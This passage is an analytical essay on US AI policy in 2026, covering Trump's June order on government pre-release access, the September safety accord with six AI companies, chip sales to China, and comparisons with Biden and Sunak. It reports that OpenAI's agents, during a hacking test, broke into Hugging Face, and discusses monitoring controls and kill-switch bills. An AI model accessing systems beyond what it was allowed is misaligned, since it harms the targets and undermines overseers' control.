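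On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on checking frontier models before release. The National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence and protects secret government systems, uses a classified test to decide which models have especially advanced hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the developers as "voluntold", meaning that the government had volunteered them.

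Ten days later the administration did restrict a company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a post on a partisan website. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone from both models. The company said it had about 90 minutes' warning.

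In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pressure for new rules grew, but in September Axios reported that Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, and they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that on 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

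That same day Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four safeguards that the companies promised:

- controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that the controls work
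- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently
- a committee of the company's board to oversee all of this

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. He also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

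After his party lost the midterms, Trump wrote that he was 100% behind super intelligence, according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*. Yet on 20 November, after another meeting with Xi, he announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would apply. On 3 December officials and the six companies set dates for the accord. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and aim for its board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

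### The administration's case for voluntary rules

The administration believes that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most in wealth and security. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) argues that allies should adopt American technology for the same reason. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the most capable systems might come from China.

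Officials also want AI to strengthen the country's defences quickly. The June order created a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and repair software flaws, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools. It also prioritised prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. If criminals are the main danger, a long approval process could delay the tools defenders need. This argument is weaker when a model attacks a system that its operators never meant it to access, because there may be no criminal to prosecute.

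David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, also worries about free speech. He expects Democrats to create a federal AI department that approves models only after companies remove what officials consider misinformation. Some Democrats do want a powerful regulator. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected senator, campaigned for an agency that could block releases and order shutdowns. But Congress could let an agency test models for hacking ability without giving it any say over political content. Trump's own order on ideological bias also uses government power to influence what models say, although it covers only models the government uses.

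Trump sees AI as a driver of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). When technology shares fell sharply after the midterms, he blamed the Democrats, as Știrile ProTV's *Trump acuză democrații pentru prăbușirea burselor* reports.

### What each explanation predicts

If Trump's disposition drives AI policy, his decisions should follow from beliefs he held before AI became prominent and stay much the same when his advisers and the news change. He has long opposed regulation. In January 2017 he told agencies to find two existing regulations to remove for every new one.

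If advisers and donors drive policy, it should match what people with access to the president want and shift when those people change. Rivalry with China should lead to light rules at home and tight limits on what China can buy. If public opinion matters most, rules should become stricter as voters grow more worried, especially before an election. Alarming incidents should soon lead to stricter rules aimed at the kind of failure that occurred.

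The table gives a judgement on whether each outside influence predicts what Trump did. "No test" means no major AI incident had yet put pressure on him.

| Decision | Advisers and donors | Rivalry with China | Public opinion | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No test |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No test |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No test |
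| Chip sales to China, December 2025 | Yes | Disputed | No | No test |
| Voluntary access for government, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Accord with six companies, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Promise of guardrails with China, November 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The repeal and the Action Plan are weak evidence of Trump's personal influence, because his advisers, donors and party all wanted similar policies. Almost any Republican elected on the 2024 platform would have cancelled Biden's order.

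The order against state laws is more informative because Republicans disagreed about it. Josh Hawley or Ron DeSantis would presumably not have signed it as president, so it mattered who held the office. Trump had also argued for the policy in a Truth Social post on 18 November 2025, where he called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to put it in the defence bill or pass it separately. But Sacks had been promoting the idea since the summer, so we cannot tell how far Trump was acting on his own conviction.

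Rivalry with China does not easily explain the chip sales. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for them for months and built a close relationship with Trump. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Trump argues that China will make its own chips if Americans refuse to sell them. He may be right, but if rivalry can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it cannot be used to predict which policy a government will choose. Within his cabinet, Lutnick favoured sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more wary of China.

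Industry kept its access to Trump after Sacks, its best-known ally, left his post three months before the June order. Technology billionaires talked Trump out of a stronger order in May, and Sacks was still defending the administration in June, when he said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The timing of the June order is therefore weak evidence of advisers' influence. The directive against Anthropic could reflect real fears about security or hostility towards a company that had refused the government's terms for military use, and no evidence published so far distinguishes between these explanations.

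Public opinion explains the least about Trump's AI policy. Most voters in both parties wanted more regulation, but Trump proposed no new rules for developers, even after his party lost Congress. He did respond to complaints about problems that voters could see for themselves. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children and to stop electricity costs from surging. In November Trump told communities to make data centres pay them, but not to shut the centres out.

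### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents took part. The attack is a useful case for judging individual leaders' influence because no politician chose its timing, and Trump and Congress had to respond to the same news.

Trump relied on voluntary measures both before and after the attack, but their content changed. The June order concerned the weeks before a model's release, but the attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The September accord addresses this failure better because companies promise to monitor models during training as well as deployment, and to make sure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine connects this wording with recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

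Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the two measures as opposite moves, first towards government scrutiny and then back towards self-policing. However, the June order is still in force, so the accord added promises without removing the old ones. These promises are also loose because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

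We also cannot credit the attack alone for the accord. By the end of September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, the company's chief executive had called for slower development, and an election was five weeks away. The companies may also have hoped a voluntary accord would make a law less likely, although its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps".

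Congress responded faster but passed nothing. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

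Yet the bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it, because it covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. In September the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

Another Republican president might have gone further than Trump after the same attack. Although a Republican Congress also failed to pass a law, Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the midterms. The bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium a year earlier. Even if the report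 is accurate, though, negotiating a bill commits a senator to very little.

A series of outages in November affected email, banking and air travel. Clayton said investigators had ruled out a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by a foreign state. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director but announced no binding rule for AI developers.

### Is changing course part of his character?

Trump has changed what he says about AI much more than what he signs. Within ten weeks he called its dangers a hoax, agreed to discuss them with China, said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, and then promised joint guardrails. Some of these statements are less contradictory than they look, because a president can oppose worldwide rules and still want an agreement between two countries. For example, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the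 day before he announced the guardrails.

When a leader changes course, the most likely cause is a change in circumstances, because the leader's personality has stayed the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to a leader who is changeable by nature. But calling Trump changeable doesn't explain his decisions unless we can say when he will change, because any decision would fit that description.

Trump may become more cooperative after meeting a rival in person. His tone towards North Korea changed in 2018 after he met Kim Jong Un, and both of his overtures to China on AI followed meetings with Xi Jinping. But governments often use summits to announce what their officials have already negotiated, so a steadier president might have produced the same pattern. A written agreement with China would suggest that his talk of AI guardrails was more than a passing remark.

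Trump's signed measures on AI developers are much more consistent. From the repeal of Biden's order to the accord, he preferred to leave decisions to companies, except when the administration was in a dispute with a particular company or had security concerns about it. A lasting dislike of regulation would explain this, and so would the industry's steady access to him, though he may well choose advisers from the industry because they already agree with him.

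Trump intervened most personally at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship that raised security concerns, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they did so by 23 November. Few presidents would have involved themselves so closely in a company's choice of chief executive. In the same weeks, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and Trump said that China should get only older chips. The scandal appears to have led to tighter chip policy even as Trump protected Huang.

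### The power to say no

A president's preferences may matter most in stopping bills from becoming law. Trump promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. By Lau and colleagues' count on 1 December, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

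The election also leaves Trump's orders in place. According to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Congress can investigate these orders or refuse to fund them, but is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without his signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards lighter rules that Trump might accept. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly suggests that Democrats build on the White House's March proposals, though he doubts that this would satisfy all their voters.

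### Biden's order of 2023

Biden also began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 his White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to commit to testing their models internally and externally before release. Trump secured similar commitments three years later.

Three months after that, Biden made some of it compulsory. The White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. Trump could have tried to use the same law after the Hugging Face attack, so lack of support in Congress cannot fully explain why he did not.

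Aides described Biden as personally alarmed. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the president had told him that the normal pace of government was too slow. Aides have good reason to make a president look engaged, so these accounts should be read with some caution.

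Biden's officials published principles for protecting people from harmful AI in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. They would probably have wanted an executive order under any Democratic president once ChatGPT made the subject urgent. If the aides are right, Biden's own interest brought the order forward, perhaps by several months.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Sunak changed course in 2023 as well. In March his government published a plan to regulate AI lightly through existing agencies, with little attention to the risk of human extinction. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced the first global summit on AI safety.

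Events clearly influenced Sunak, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March and prominent researchers were warning that AI could cause human extinction. But other heads of government heard the same warnings and did not call a summit like his. Sunak had studied business at Stanford, near Silicon Valley, and was strongly interested in the technology industry. He also had political reasons, as his party was far behind in the polls and Britain was looking for an international role after leaving the European Union.

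Sunak invited China to the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, despite objections from within his own party. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also created an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, but said he would not rush to regulate.

Sunak's interest in AI drew attention to the subject, brought rivals together and led to a new public body. It did not produce binding rules, even though his party had a majority in the House of Commons. Biden did adopt binding rules, so a leader's personal interest in AI does not determine what kind of policy they choose.

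Labour kept the new institute after defeating Sunak in the 2024 election, but gave it a name that emphasised security. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the American institute created around the same time survived. His administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed and whether losses of staff and leaders have weakened its independence.
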